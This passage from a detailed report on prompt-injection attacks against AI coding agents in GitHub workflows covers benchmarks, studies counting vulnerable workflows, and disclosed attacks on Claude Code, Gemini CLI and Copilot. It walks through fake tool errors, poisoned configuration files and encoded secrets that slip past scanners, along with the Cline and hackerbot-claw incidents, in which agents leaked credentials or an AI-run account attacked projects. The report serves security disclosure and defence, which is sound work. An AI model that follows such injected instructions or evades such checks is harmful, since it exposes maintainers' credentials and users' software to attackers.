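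More capable models were not consistently more resistant in these results. Sonnet 5 is smaller than Opus 5 but resisted attacks far better. Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model, largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers in coding, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), although it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 variants, however, the most capable, Sol, was also the most resistant, according to July figures quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). An attacker still had a 20.0% chance of succeeding against Sol within 15 attempts, compared with 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

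### Do these tests include a plausible but harmful requirement?

The published measures of prompt injection mostly test whether an attack can make an agent do something that has no place in the user's task. In Anthropic's example, an email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward private messages, and the attack succeeds if the agent does so. Some of these attacks surely include a believable excuse for the action. The measures do not count patches that fix a bug and also add a security weakness.

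The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* is closer to an issue-tracker setting. It gives an agent a real bug to fix and places a malicious instruction in the issue, a code comment or a README file. It then scores whether the agent resisted the instruction, fixed the bug and noticed the attack. This too is a test of hidden instructions, so an agent could pass and still write the helper requested in a SWEADV issue.

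Results for Opus 4.5 suggest that the difference matters. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong prompt injection from Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time. SWEADV's texts, also with one attempt each, succeeded on 176 issues. Even if the model had resisted the attack on every untested issue, the success rate would be 23% of the full set, about five times the rate for prompt injection. The two tests differ in many ways, so this ratio is only rough.

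A model's resistance to hidden instructions also does not reliably predict how it treats a harmful request in the task itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but refused openly malicious user requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An insecure requirement in a bug report falls between these two cases, because a stranger writes it but a maintainer gives it to the agent as a task.

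## How can an issue take over the agent while it is working?

An attacker who wants to use the agent's access can write an issue that makes the agent reveal a password or change the repository during the run. She doesn't have to wait for somebody to merge the patch, as she would if she had planted a weakness in it.

These attacks often go through triage bots that start automatically. Aikido, a security company, described the pattern in December 2025. In 2026, researchers found it in repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the agents.

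### Three conditions for an attack

Suppose the date-handling library has a bot that labels new issues. A stranger can steal a credential through it if three conditions hold:

1. Her text reaches the model. The workflow may paste the issue into the prompt, or the agent may fetch it with a tool.
2. The agent can reach something valuable. The job may hold a GitHub access token, cloud credentials, or the API key that pays for the model.
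3. The result can get out. The agent may be able to post a comment, edit the issue, push a commit or contact a website. Anyone can also read the logs of a public project's workflows.

*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term from the programmer Simon Willison. The term describes data theft, but an attacker who wants sabotage doesn't need to get data out, so an agent that can push code or delete labels is dangerous even if no data can leave. Microsoft accounts for this by treating the ability to change things as equivalent to the ability to communicate.

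A triage bot can easily meet all three conditions even if the maintainers make no obvious mistake. It has to read strangers' issues and write a label back, and it usually needs at least one key to run.

### Steering the agent, or steering its answer

Wang and colleagues name the two kinds of influence that make a workflow vulnerable under their definition. In a prompt-to-agent attack, the issue steers how the agent uses its tools. In a prompt-to-script attack, the issue steers the model's answer, which a later script uses, so the model doesn't need any tools.

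One of GitHub's official template workflows had a prompt-to-script flaw. The template sends each new issue to a model for a short summary, then posts the summary as a comment. Its last step used to paste the summary into a shell command between single quotation marks. GitHub inserts the text before the shell reads the command, so an apostrophe in the summary, even in a word like "doesn't", could end the quoted text early, and the shell would treat the rest as part of the command. An attacker could write an issue that tried to make the model end its summary with commands of the attacker's choice. If that worked, the commands would run in a job whose token could edit issues.

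GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary to the shell as a variable, which the shell treats as plain text. But projects had already copied the old version, and the fix did not update those copies. Wang and colleagues found the old version in 93 other workflows.

An official Google example had a milder flaw. Gemini read a batch of issues and returned a list of issue numbers and labels, which a script then applied. The script checked the labels but not the numbers, so an attacker could write an issue that caused the script to relabel an issue or pull request outside the batch. More than 100 workflows used this example or a close variant, according to Wang and colleagues. Google has since fixed the flaw.

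### How common is the flaw?

Wang and colleagues wrote TaintAWI, a static analysis program for workflow files, to count vulnerable workflows. They first collected 1,033 actions, reusable components that a workflow can call, from GitHub's AI category and their own searches. A language model recorded which inputs of each action reach a prompt, which outputs carry the response to that prompt, and whether the action checks who started it. The researchers reviewed 100 of these records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions had a setting to control who could start them.

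TaintAWI then traces text that an outsider can write, such as the body of an issue, through each workflow into a prompt, the model's answer, and any later script that receives the answer. If a prompt contains an outsider's text, the program treats the whole answer as influenced by the outsider. Finally, it discards paths that an access check blocks.

| Stage of the analysis | Workflows |
|---|---|
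| Use at least one of the AI actions | 13,392 |
| Outsider's text can reach an agent or a later script, ignoring access checks | 881 |
| An access check blocks the path | 362 |
| Reported as vulnerable | 519 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 496 |
| False positives | 23 |

About 3.7% of the workflows were therefore vulnerable. The researchers confirmed the vulnerabilities by reading the workflow files, not by attacking them, and acknowledge that some would be hard to exploit in practice, for instance because the workflow fails whenever it runs. Nobody had previously reported 343 of the 496. Of those 343, 156 were in repositories with no stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and no record of a successful workflow run, so nearly half of the new findings probably put few people at risk. Maintainers had responded in 26 cases and had accepted or fixed 24.

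The program also misses some vulnerable workflows. Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that other tools had raised and TaintAWI had not, and 13 were real. None of the four other tools caught more than 78 of the 496 confirmed cases, but that comparison favours TaintAWI, because all 496 came from its own reports.

A bigger gap may come from workflows that give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text. The text never passes through the workflow file, so TaintAWI would presumably have nothing to trace. Wang and colleagues recommend this arrangement as a safer pattern, provided the agent fetches the text with restricted commands, but one of the most serious attacks of 2026, on Anthropic's triage bot, worked against a workflow built this way.

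The share of vulnerable workflows varied enormously between actions. The last column below is calculated from the study's counts and is approximate:

| Action | What it runs | Workflows using it | Confirmed vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference (GitHub) | A model without tools | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| run-gemini-cli (Google) | Coding agent | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| claude-code-base-action (Anthropic) | Coding agent | 227 | 20 | 9% |
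| codex-action (OpenAI) | Coding agent | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| claude-code-action (Anthropic) | Coding agent | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The main Claude Code action does not run for people without write access unless a project changes the setting, whereas GitHub's ai-inference has no such check. This default probably explains much of the difference, although projects also use the two actions for different jobs. Only 31 confirmed cases use Google's action, so most of the 100-odd workflows based on its example must be outside the confirmed set.

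Most of these flaws therefore don't involve a coding agent. Of the 496 cases, 419 were prompt-to-script and 103 were prompt-to-agent, with 26 in both groups. In 429 cases, the text came from an issue's title or body. The outsider could influence a change on GitHub, such as a label or comment, in 391 cases, and a shell command or another tool in 307.

### Attacks on live pipelines

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks by running them in temporary repositories. For each run, the software creates a repository with a functioning workflow and credentials, posts the attack, waits for the job to finish, records what happened and deletes the repository. A script checks for visible results, such as a token in a comment. If the attack aims to make an AI reviewer overlook bad code, a language model judges the review, and the researchers inspected each of the verdicts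 they report.

Live runs matter because an attack's success often depends on small details of the machine. For example, GitHub's standard step for copying a repository onto the machine leaves an access token in a settings file by default. The researchers compared the live results of 69 combinations of attack, model and task with the predictions of three benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Of the 69 combinations, 14 worked live. AgentDojo, the best of the three benchmarks, predicted four of those 14, and the other two predicted none. The simulated machines had no leftover token. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight attacks that failed on the real system.

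The main experiment covered eleven named attacks on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Isbarov and colleagues ran each combination of attack, workflow and model five times, and on GitHub all five runs always agreed. Grouped by where the attacker's text was, the results are:

| Location and aim of the text | Attack-workflow pairs | Worked with at least one model |
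|---|---|---|
| Configuration file in a pull request: theft or a misleading review | 7 | 7 |
| Pull request description: theft or a misleading review | 6 | 3 |
| Pull request description: running up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |
| Issue body: theft of a token or private information | 6 | 1 |

The configuration-file attacks exploit files such as CLAUDE.md, where maintainers leave standing instructions for an agent. An attacker adds such a file to her pull request, the workflow copies it onto the machine, and the agent loads it as if the maintainers had written it. An instruction to reveal the Gemini API key failed in every run when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded in every run when it was in a configuration file. Two of the newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted the configuration-file attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

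Someone who can only file an issue can't add a configuration file, and only one attack made through an issue worked. It targeted a Cline bot that used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. Any account could start the bot with a comment, and a request phrased as a routine diagnostic made it list the owner's private repositories. Attempts to steal the GitHub token through an issue failed on all three workflows tested.

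This is only slightly reassuring about the tested models. The attack failed in all five runs, but that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. The issue also contained a fairly open request for the token, under the pretext of a credential audit, and a more patient attacker would rewrite the issue until it worked. Lisichkin reports that Gemini refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name and then obeyed an attack that never mentioned secrets.

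Isbarov and colleagues also tried defences against nine of the pull request attacks. Stopping the copying step from saving its token reduced the successful attacks from nine to six and affected none of the five honest tasks. Also restricting the agent's tools and removing Markdown files reduced the successful attacks to two, but made one honest task fail. They did not test these settings against the issue attacks.

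### From one issue to write access

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) shows how an attacker could combine several small mistakes to take over a repository. It examines Claude Code's GitHub Action, the Anthropic component that had few vulnerable workflows in the count above. RyotaK, of the security company GMO Flatt Security, reported the first flaw on 12 January 2026 and published his account on 1 June.

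By default, the action can change a project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. It checks that whoever triggered it has write access to the project, but this check approved any account whose name marked it as a bot. Anyone can create a GitHub bot, install it on their own repository and use it to open issues in any public project, even one whose administrators never installed it. The action has two modes, and the one that runs automated tasks such as triage lacked the other's check that the account belonged to a person.

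RyotaK applied this to the triage workflow in Claude Code's own repository. In that workflow, Claude received the number of a new issue and instructions to fetch its text with a GitHub tool. Claude also had permission to edit issues.

The malicious issue's description imitated an error message from the fetching tool and suggested how to try again. Claude treated this as a real failure and followed the suggestion. An issue's text and a tool's error message both reach the model as the output of a tool call, so the imitation only had to look plausible.

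The false recovery step led Claude to a system file that lists a running program's environment variables, including any secrets the workflow has passed to that program. The workflow permitted only a few tools, but Claude Code runs some simple file-reading commands without asking for approval. Claude then used its permission to edit issues to copy the secrets into the issue's description, where the attacker could read them.

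A workflow can use two of the leaked values to request a signed statement from GitHub identifying the workflow and the repository it is running in. Claude Code's action normally sends this statement to Anthropic's server and receives an access token for the repository in return. An attacker with the two values could make the same exchange and use the token to change the project's code and workflows.

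A similar workflow ran in the repository that contains the action's own code. An attacker could have altered the action there and reached the projects that depend on it. RyotaK shows a test commit he made by exploiting the vulnerability, but describes the spread to other projects only as a possible attack.

### Editing a trusted person's issue

RyotaK also found a route that didn't need a bot. Anthropic's example triage workflow used a setting that let anyone start it, and many projects copied the example. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky and advised using it only in workflows with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. But permission to label issues also includes permission to edit them, which is enough to reach the code in three steps:

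1. The attacker opens an issue that makes Claude include the workflow's GitHub token in its summary of the run. Anyone can read the summary. The token can edit issues but not code.
2. She waits for a maintainer to mention Claude in an issue, and uses the token to add her instructions before Claude reads it.
3. A second workflow accepts the issue because a maintainer opened it. This workflow can obtain the more powerful token, and Claude leaks the values needed for the exchange.

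The timing would be difficult. Lisichkin, who planned an attack on a Google repository using a similar token, notes that such tokens work only while the workflow is running, so his attack keeps the workflow running for another five minutes. RyotaK doesn't explain how the attacker would keep the first token valid while waiting for a maintainer.

Anthropic responded with a separate fix for each weakness:

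| Weakness | Fix |
|---|---|
| Any bot passed the permission check | Require a human account by default in both modes |
| Anyone could read Claude's summary of a run | Turn the summary off by default |
| A command for viewing issues could also send data to an outside address | Accept only an issue number |
| Commands that Claude started inherited the workflow's secrets | Remove the secrets before the command starts |
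| An attacker could edit a maintainer's issue before Claude read it | Ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts |

The bot check took four days to fix. Fixing the rest took several rounds between February and April, while RyotaK found ways around some of the fixes. He received $4,800 in total. In February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent. RyotaK still advises projects not to let untrusted users start the action, because he has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

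### Fixes that covered only one path

Microsoft found that removing secrets from shell commands did not fully protect them, because Claude Code's separate file-reading tool runs inside the main program, where the secrets remain. In a lab test, Microsoft's researchers used this tool to obtain the workflow's Anthropic API key.

The attack text presented the task as a compliance review and asked Claude to leave out the beginning of the key. This got past both Claude's tendency to refuse to reveal credentials and GitHub's secret scanner, which looks for known key formats. An attacker could easily add the missing characters, since they are the same for every Anthropic key. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking the tool from reading several sensitive system files, and Microsoft published its findings in June.

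Microsoft began the research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. One of these repositories was a copy of a large documentation project, where someone filed an issue requesting "diagnostic telemetry". In response, the project's bot prepared a change that added an invisible image to a page. If someone had merged the change, the page would have sent visitors' login tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes the issue's author was using the copy to test attacks.

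Google had a similar problem with an incomplete fix. Its triage bots ran Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, in a mode that automatically approves every action. The workflow listed the few commands the agent was supposed to use, but Gemini CLI ignored the list in this mode. In April 2026, Lisichkin opened an issue in Google's Draco repository, and the bot published its API key and identity credentials in that issue. He removed them and reported the leak.

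Lisichkin then worked out how to take over Gemini CLI's own repository. The maintainers had withheld the GitHub token from the agent, but the copying step had saved it on disk. An attacker who controlled the agent could make it find the token and send it back, then use the token to start another workflow that had permission to change code. Lisichkin demonstrated this only on his own copy of the workflows, after relaxing the prompt that normally restricts the agent. The demonstration shows what an attacker could do once the injection works, but not how often it would work.

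On 24 April, Google released a version that enforces the list. But *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how the agent could still run any command in Google's triage workflows. The workflows stored the list under an old setting name that newer versions of the program no longer read, so the program gave the agent unlimited access instead of stopping with an error.

An attacker could have used this to steal cloud credentials and gain editor rights over a Google Cloud project. Google said the project was a sandbox used only for triage, but other organisations that used its public setup script got the same excessive permission. Lisichkin again relaxed the prompt in his test copy. He reported the problem on 11 June, and Google introduced its first fixes within a week.

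The list of allowed tools would have helped if the program had enforced it. Before Lisichkin noticed that the program was ignoring the list, he tried to steal the credentials with only the two tools it allowed, one to read files and one to print text. The model printed about 900 of the token's more than 3,000 characters and then lost track.

### Copilot and the filters on the way out

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, April 2026) describes attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Aonan Guan worked on the Google and GitHub attacks with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In all three attacks, the stolen credentials left through GitHub, so the attacker didn't need their own server.

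Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put the title of a pull request straight into its prompt. A malicious title made Claude list the secrets of running programs and post them as a "security finding". An issue and increasingly insistent comments led the agent in Google's Gemini CLI Action to publish its API key in a comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack, because a maintainer first had to assign the issue to it. Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, so a maintainer would see only a harmless request to debug something. GitHub had also added three safeguards, and the attack got past each of them:

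- GitHub removed secrets from the shell that Copilot used, but other programs on the same machine still had them, and the shell could inspect those programs.
- A scanner checked Copilot's changes for credentials before they left the machine. It looked for the usual beginnings of GitHub tokens, and simple encoding hid these.
- A firewall blocked unknown websites but had to allow GitHub. The encoded secrets left in a file in Copilot's own pull request.

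The file contained four credentials. The firewall could not block this channel without also blocking the agent's normal work, because Copilot has to send its changes to GitHub.

Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. It blocked the command Guan used, but he points out that other commands give the same result. Anthropic also said the action was not designed to withstand prompt injection. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue and later paid $500, calling the problem an architectural limitation. According to Kelly, none of the three companies published an advisory or requested an entry in the public CVE catalogue. Users of older versions may therefore not have known they needed to update.

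### Novee's findings at Black Hat

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. In *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Witts (2026) calls their common weakness a "trust handoff" failure and reports that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories with the agents in their default configurations.

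Hidden instructions in an issue could make Claude Code run the attacker's code on the workflow's machine, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. A later flaw let the attacker steal data by encoding it in requests to a repository they controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In Codex, the attacker's instructions carried over from one pass of the workflow to the next, according to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD*. An injection in an early, harmless-looking pass could therefore affect a later one.

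In the Gemini CLI flaw, a crafted settings file in the repository could run commands on the machine before the agent's sandbox started. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes the research as showing that a single untrusted issue could compromise a workflow, but an issue on its own can't add a file to a repository. For Gemini CLI, the attacker probably needed a pull request or some other way to supply the file. Google fixed this flaw in the same April release that made Gemini CLI enforce its list of permitted commands. According to PointGuard AI, nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee presented its findings.

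## Has this happened outside research?

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline, using a credential that had probably leaked through the project's issue triage bot. This is the clearest known case of an issue leading to a harmful release. Attackers also posted instructions for agents on other public trackers during 2026, but most of the confirmed damage came through pull requests.

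### How Cline's triage bot exposed its release credentials

Cline is an editor extension and command-line program with more than 5 million installations, according to the company. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude on every new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it, and Claude could run shell commands, edit files and browse the web. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) explains how a stranger could use this workflow to gain access to Cline's releases.

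The workflow pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like a tool error and included an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline's repository but led to code in somebody else's copy of it. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, runs a package's installation script automatically, so the attacker's code would run before Claude could inspect it.

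An attacker who controlled this job would have found little to steal. Its GitHub token could edit issues but not code, and the only other secret was the API key that paid for Claude. The publishing credentials were in a different workflow, which released a test version of Cline every night. But the two workflows shared a build cache, where jobs store downloaded dependencies for later jobs to reuse. That made an indirect attack possible:

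1. The attacker fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk. The triage job can't overwrite or delete existing entries, but since November 2025 GitHub has removed the least recently used ones as soon as a cache exceeds 10 GB.
2. The attacker saves altered dependencies under the names that the nightly job looks for.
3. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job loads these dependencies and runs the attacker's code, which copies the publishing credentials.

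The nightly credentials also worked for Cline's main releases. The two extension stores, VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, tie a credential to the publisher rather than to one extension. On npm, the nightly and main versions were the same package. Cline's production release workflow required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the credentials could publish outside that workflow.

### The token that stayed active

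Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He followed up on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February. He received only an automatic-looking reply with a ticket number, and he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes, according to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's account of the incident. The bot had been open to any GitHub user for 50 days.

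Cline then replaced its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. npm's token page for the organisation didn't list the exposed token, so staff who checked the page saw no active tokens. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials for npm and Open VSX. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

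At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only functional change was an added installation step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, partly because it came from a user account instead of Cline's usual automated pipeline (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Cline published a clean version about eight hours after the unauthorised one. Its audit found no unauthorised releases of the editor extensions.

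### How many people did the release affect?

Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. Cline's post-mortem gives no number of installations, and neither does its security advisory, which appears in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026).

A download count is a poor measure of affected users, because one machine can download the same version several times, and automated build systems and security scanners also download packages. According to the security company Socket, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline's program had around 90,000 npm downloads a week. That is about 4,300 every eight hours, so the reported figure is close to normal traffic. The number of people who ended up with OpenClaw is unknown, and probably well below 4,000.

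Cline rated the incident's severity as low. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without permission because it has broad access to the user's machine and runs a background service that an attacker could exploit. But the security company Endor Labs also rated the impact low because the release neither installed nor started that service, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The low rating fits the harm that occurred but understates the weakness, because the same token could have published a version that stole every user's passwords.

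### Was the issue really the way in?

Khan showed only that the first step works. He tested it with his own API key on a mirror of Cline's repository, never on the real one. Claude followed the malicious issue title in every attempt, but Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made.

He did notice that some of Cline's nightly release jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February. The failures had a pattern typical of Cacheract, a tool he had published for demonstrating cache attacks. He thought the triage bot was the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. In his later timeline, he wrote only that the person behind the 17 February release had "presumably" exploited the same flaw.

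Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Bargury used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, to recover a deleted issue from Cline's real repository. An account named glthub-actions, with an "l" in place of the first "i", had opened it on 28 January. The title copied Khan's test and pointed to a package whose installation script downloaded and ran more code. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

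Khan tested the attack on a public mirror, where his trial issues were visible from 2 January. Someone watching his activity could therefore copy the attack while his report to Cline went unanswered.

In an earlier note, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, Bargury describes this issue as the confirmed entry point. The evidence doesn't quite establish that:

| Step | Evidence | Status |
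|---|---|---|
| A malicious title can make Claude run an attacker's code | Khan's tests in a mirror | Demonstrated |
| Someone filed such a title on Cline's repository | The recovered issue | Documented |
| Claude followed the instructions there | Nightly jobs began to fail three days later; nobody has published the log of the triage run | Inferred |
| The attacker stole credentials through the cache | The failures resemble Cacheract's; an anonymous person claimed to have the credentials | Inferred |
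| Someone published version 2.3.0 with the exposed token | Cline's investigation | Confirmed by Cline |
| The same person filed the issue and published the release | No direct evidence | Unknown |

Cline's post-mortem describes the same route, but only as something an attacker could do. Even so, the attacker very likely got in through the issue, because the timing fits, the attack had worked in Khan's tests, and nobody has pointed to another way the token might have leaked.

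The attacker's identity is much less certain. Bargury attributes both the issue and the release to glthub-actions with high confidence, but a draft of his forensic report, preserved in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), lists the link between them as an open question. Almost three weeks passed between the two events, long enough for the token to have passed to someone else. Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, because the release did no real damage and the account had recently been used to attack a test repository where the software company New Relic invited people to look for flaws.

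### A search for hidden instructions

Nakibly and Babo's November 2026 study is the best evidence of how often people try to influence agents on GitHub. They combined their collection of 95 million new issues and pull requests with about 48 million issues, pull requests and comments from GH Archive, the oldest from August 2025, and searched for text hidden in HTML comments.

A first search of one month of posts for typical attack phrases left 123 candidates, but 116 of them were false positives. Many of these contained ordinary English phrases, and others came from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

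Searching for hidden text instead produced 4.9 million posts. One language model screened these, and a stronger one checked those it flagged, which left 13,141. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from the project's own template, which GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request. The researchers reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and confirmed that 2,281 contained hidden text meant for an AI agent:

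| Purpose | Posts | Share | Main authors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | The project's members and bots | An agent marks a task as taken |
| Steer what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | Contributors and project members | A request for reviews in Japanese |
| Restrict or identify agents | 345 | 15% | Projects, through their templates | A warning not to edit a section reserved for people |
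| Attack someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | Outsiders, and one person with bait issues | An instruction to send the workflow's token to an outside server |

The stronger model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 posts as attacks, but after manual review, the researchers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They also found 11 attacks that the model had put in another category.

About one in 3.3 million posts was an attack. The overall rate of hidden text for agents more than doubled between June and September 2026, mainly because more projects left notes for their own agents. The number of attacks showed no clear trend.

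### What the hidden attacks were for

Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and 4 in pull requests. More than half addressed a specific agent the project was running, usually a triage bot. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine cases, the text named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had presumably read the workflow file.

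Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets. Eight tried to control the agent's verdict, for example by giving a triage bot a fake note that the issue had already passed review. The remaining 16 tried to make the agent do some other job for the attacker. Eleven of these were copies of a bait issue that one person posted in their own repositories, asking any agent that took the task to "star" and follow their work before fixing the bug.

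Excluding those eleven, nearly all the attacks came from accounts with no connection to the project. These accounts were mostly established. Among all the attackers' accounts that still exist, the median age when they posted was 2.8 years. Some may belong to security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove an exploit works, but those services can also receive real passwords.

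Nakibly and Babo tested the attacks offline and did not measure how many succeeded on GitHub. They gave each attack to five models with fake tools and recorded a single response from each model. Four models never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight of the 43 attacks, seven of them aimed at triage bots. The test only approximates the targeted workflows, but a project that uses a cheap model to process every new issue is probably at the greatest risk.

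The 43 attacks are a minimum, because the study leaves out attacks whose instructions a reader can see. For instance, it doesn't count the issue Bargury recovered, because the malicious instructions were in the title.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked several well-known projects in late February and early March 2026. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, lists 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments from the account across nine repositories. All three work at Datadog, one of the companies the account attacked.

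The results below combine their account with that of Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*:

| Target | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Code in a pull request | Theft of a token that could change the repository |
| Akri | A script in a pull request | The attacker's code ran |
| A Microsoft repository | The name of a pull request's branch | The attacker's code ran |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | A file name in a pull request | The attacker's code ran and added a harmless commit on a separate branch |
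| ambient-code | A false instruction file for Claude, in two pull requests | Claude refused both times |
| Trivy | A changed build step in a pull request | Theft of a token and takeover of the repository |
| Datadog's main agent repository | Two issues | Claude refused both times |

Therefore, none of the successful attacks in the table started with an issue. Most of them exploited an older kind of mistake, in which a workflow runs code from a stranger's pull request or inserts a name into a shell command. These workflows would have been vulnerable even without an AI agent.

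Trivy, a widely used security scanner, suffered the worst damage. Someone used the stolen token to make Trivy's repository private, delete years of releases and upload a suspicious editor extension to Open VSX.

The attacker used the two issues at Datadog to try to take over a triage bot that ran Claude. In one, the attacker asked Claude to label every open issue, and in the other, to add the attacker to the file that assigns responsibility for code. Both issues included directions to ignore specific protective instructions in the bot's workflow, so the attacker had evidently read the workflow. Claude recognised both attempts and carried on with its normal task. Datadog's staff concluded that even a successful injection would not have exposed sensitive secrets or let the attacker add code.

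The attacker may have practised first. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* links the campaign to a throwaway account that tried the same technique a month earlier on a New Relic test repository. The account that filed the Cline issue had also tried an attack on a New Relic test repository in January. This overlap is weak evidence that the two campaigns are connected, because New Relic had invited people to attack its test repository.

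### Issues that attacked scripts instead of agents

A larger wave came on 1 September 2026. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises findings by Radware, the security company where Nakibly and Babo also work. Someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. Each contained a shell command inside an HTML comment.

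Issues were one of the entry points for this attack, but it did not rely on an AI agent. It worked only if a workflow pasted the text directly into a shell command. Radware found evidence that the command ran in two cases but could not tell whether any code had changed. Nakibly and Babo exclude this kind of attack from their 43.

### Has anyone planted a vulnerability through an issue?

Nobody appears to have found a released version of a real project containing the kind of weakness planted in the laboratory studies. In the confirmed incidents, attackers stole credentials or ran commands during the job itself.

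Two cases come close. Microsoft (2026) described one, in which a bot prepared a token-stealing change in a copy of a documentation project. Microsoft does not report that anyone merged the change.

The other case is in Nakibly and Babo's collection. The owner of a small Discord game used a coding agent to build features that players requested, and the game's bot filed these requests as issues. In September 2026, one player's request for a new command contained hidden instructions to make the command also give that player a million points and to conceal this from reviewers. The study doesn't report whether the agent complied. None of the five models complied in the offline test, but a single response is too short to show what a coding agent would eventually write.

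The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that planted vulnerabilities are rare, partly because nobody has searched for them systematically. Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text, but the insecure advice or false traceback in the laboratory attacks was in plain view. A search for suspicious phrases would probably miss such attacks too, because the text resembles an ordinary bug report.

A planted weakness would also be hard to recognise. Agents sometimes write insecure code without any attacker, so a developer who finds such code later has little reason to suspect sabotage. The best clue would be the original issue, but its author can edit it. Bargury could recover the Cline issue only because GH Archive had a copy. By August 2026, the archive held about 2% as many issues as Nakibly and Babo collected directly, so a similar issue posted today would probably be lost.

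The known incidents also overrepresent attackers who were easy to notice. Hackerbot-claw signed its work with robot and lobster emojis, and the Cline release installed a program that users could see. An attacker who planted a weakness for later use would try to avoid attention and might not exploit it for months or years.

A better reason to think planted vulnerabilities are still uncommon is that credential theft is easier. As long as many triage bots hold valuable credentials, an attacker can steal one and use it at once.

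## Can malicious issues and patches be detected?

A project can check for an attack in the issue before the agent starts, and in the patch before anyone merges it. A detector has to catch most attacks without flagging many legitimate reports, but the published studies contain much more information about catching attacks than about false alarms.

### Filters that read the issue

Przymus and colleagues tested two kinds of filter on their 51 adversarial issues. The first kind was ready-made safety classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful requests or attempts to manipulate another model. The second was general-purpose OpenAI models given a short prompt to check each report for anything suspicious or problematic. These general-purpose models answered either in plain text or in a fixed data format. To measure false alarms, the researchers also gave them 100 old issues from the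 requests library.

| Filter | Malicious reports flagged, of 51 | Honest reports flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 and 4 (Meta) | 0 | Not tested |
| PromptGuard, first version (Meta) | 3 (6%) | Not tested |
| PromptGuard 2 (Meta) | 0 | Not tested |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 5 (10%) | Not tested |
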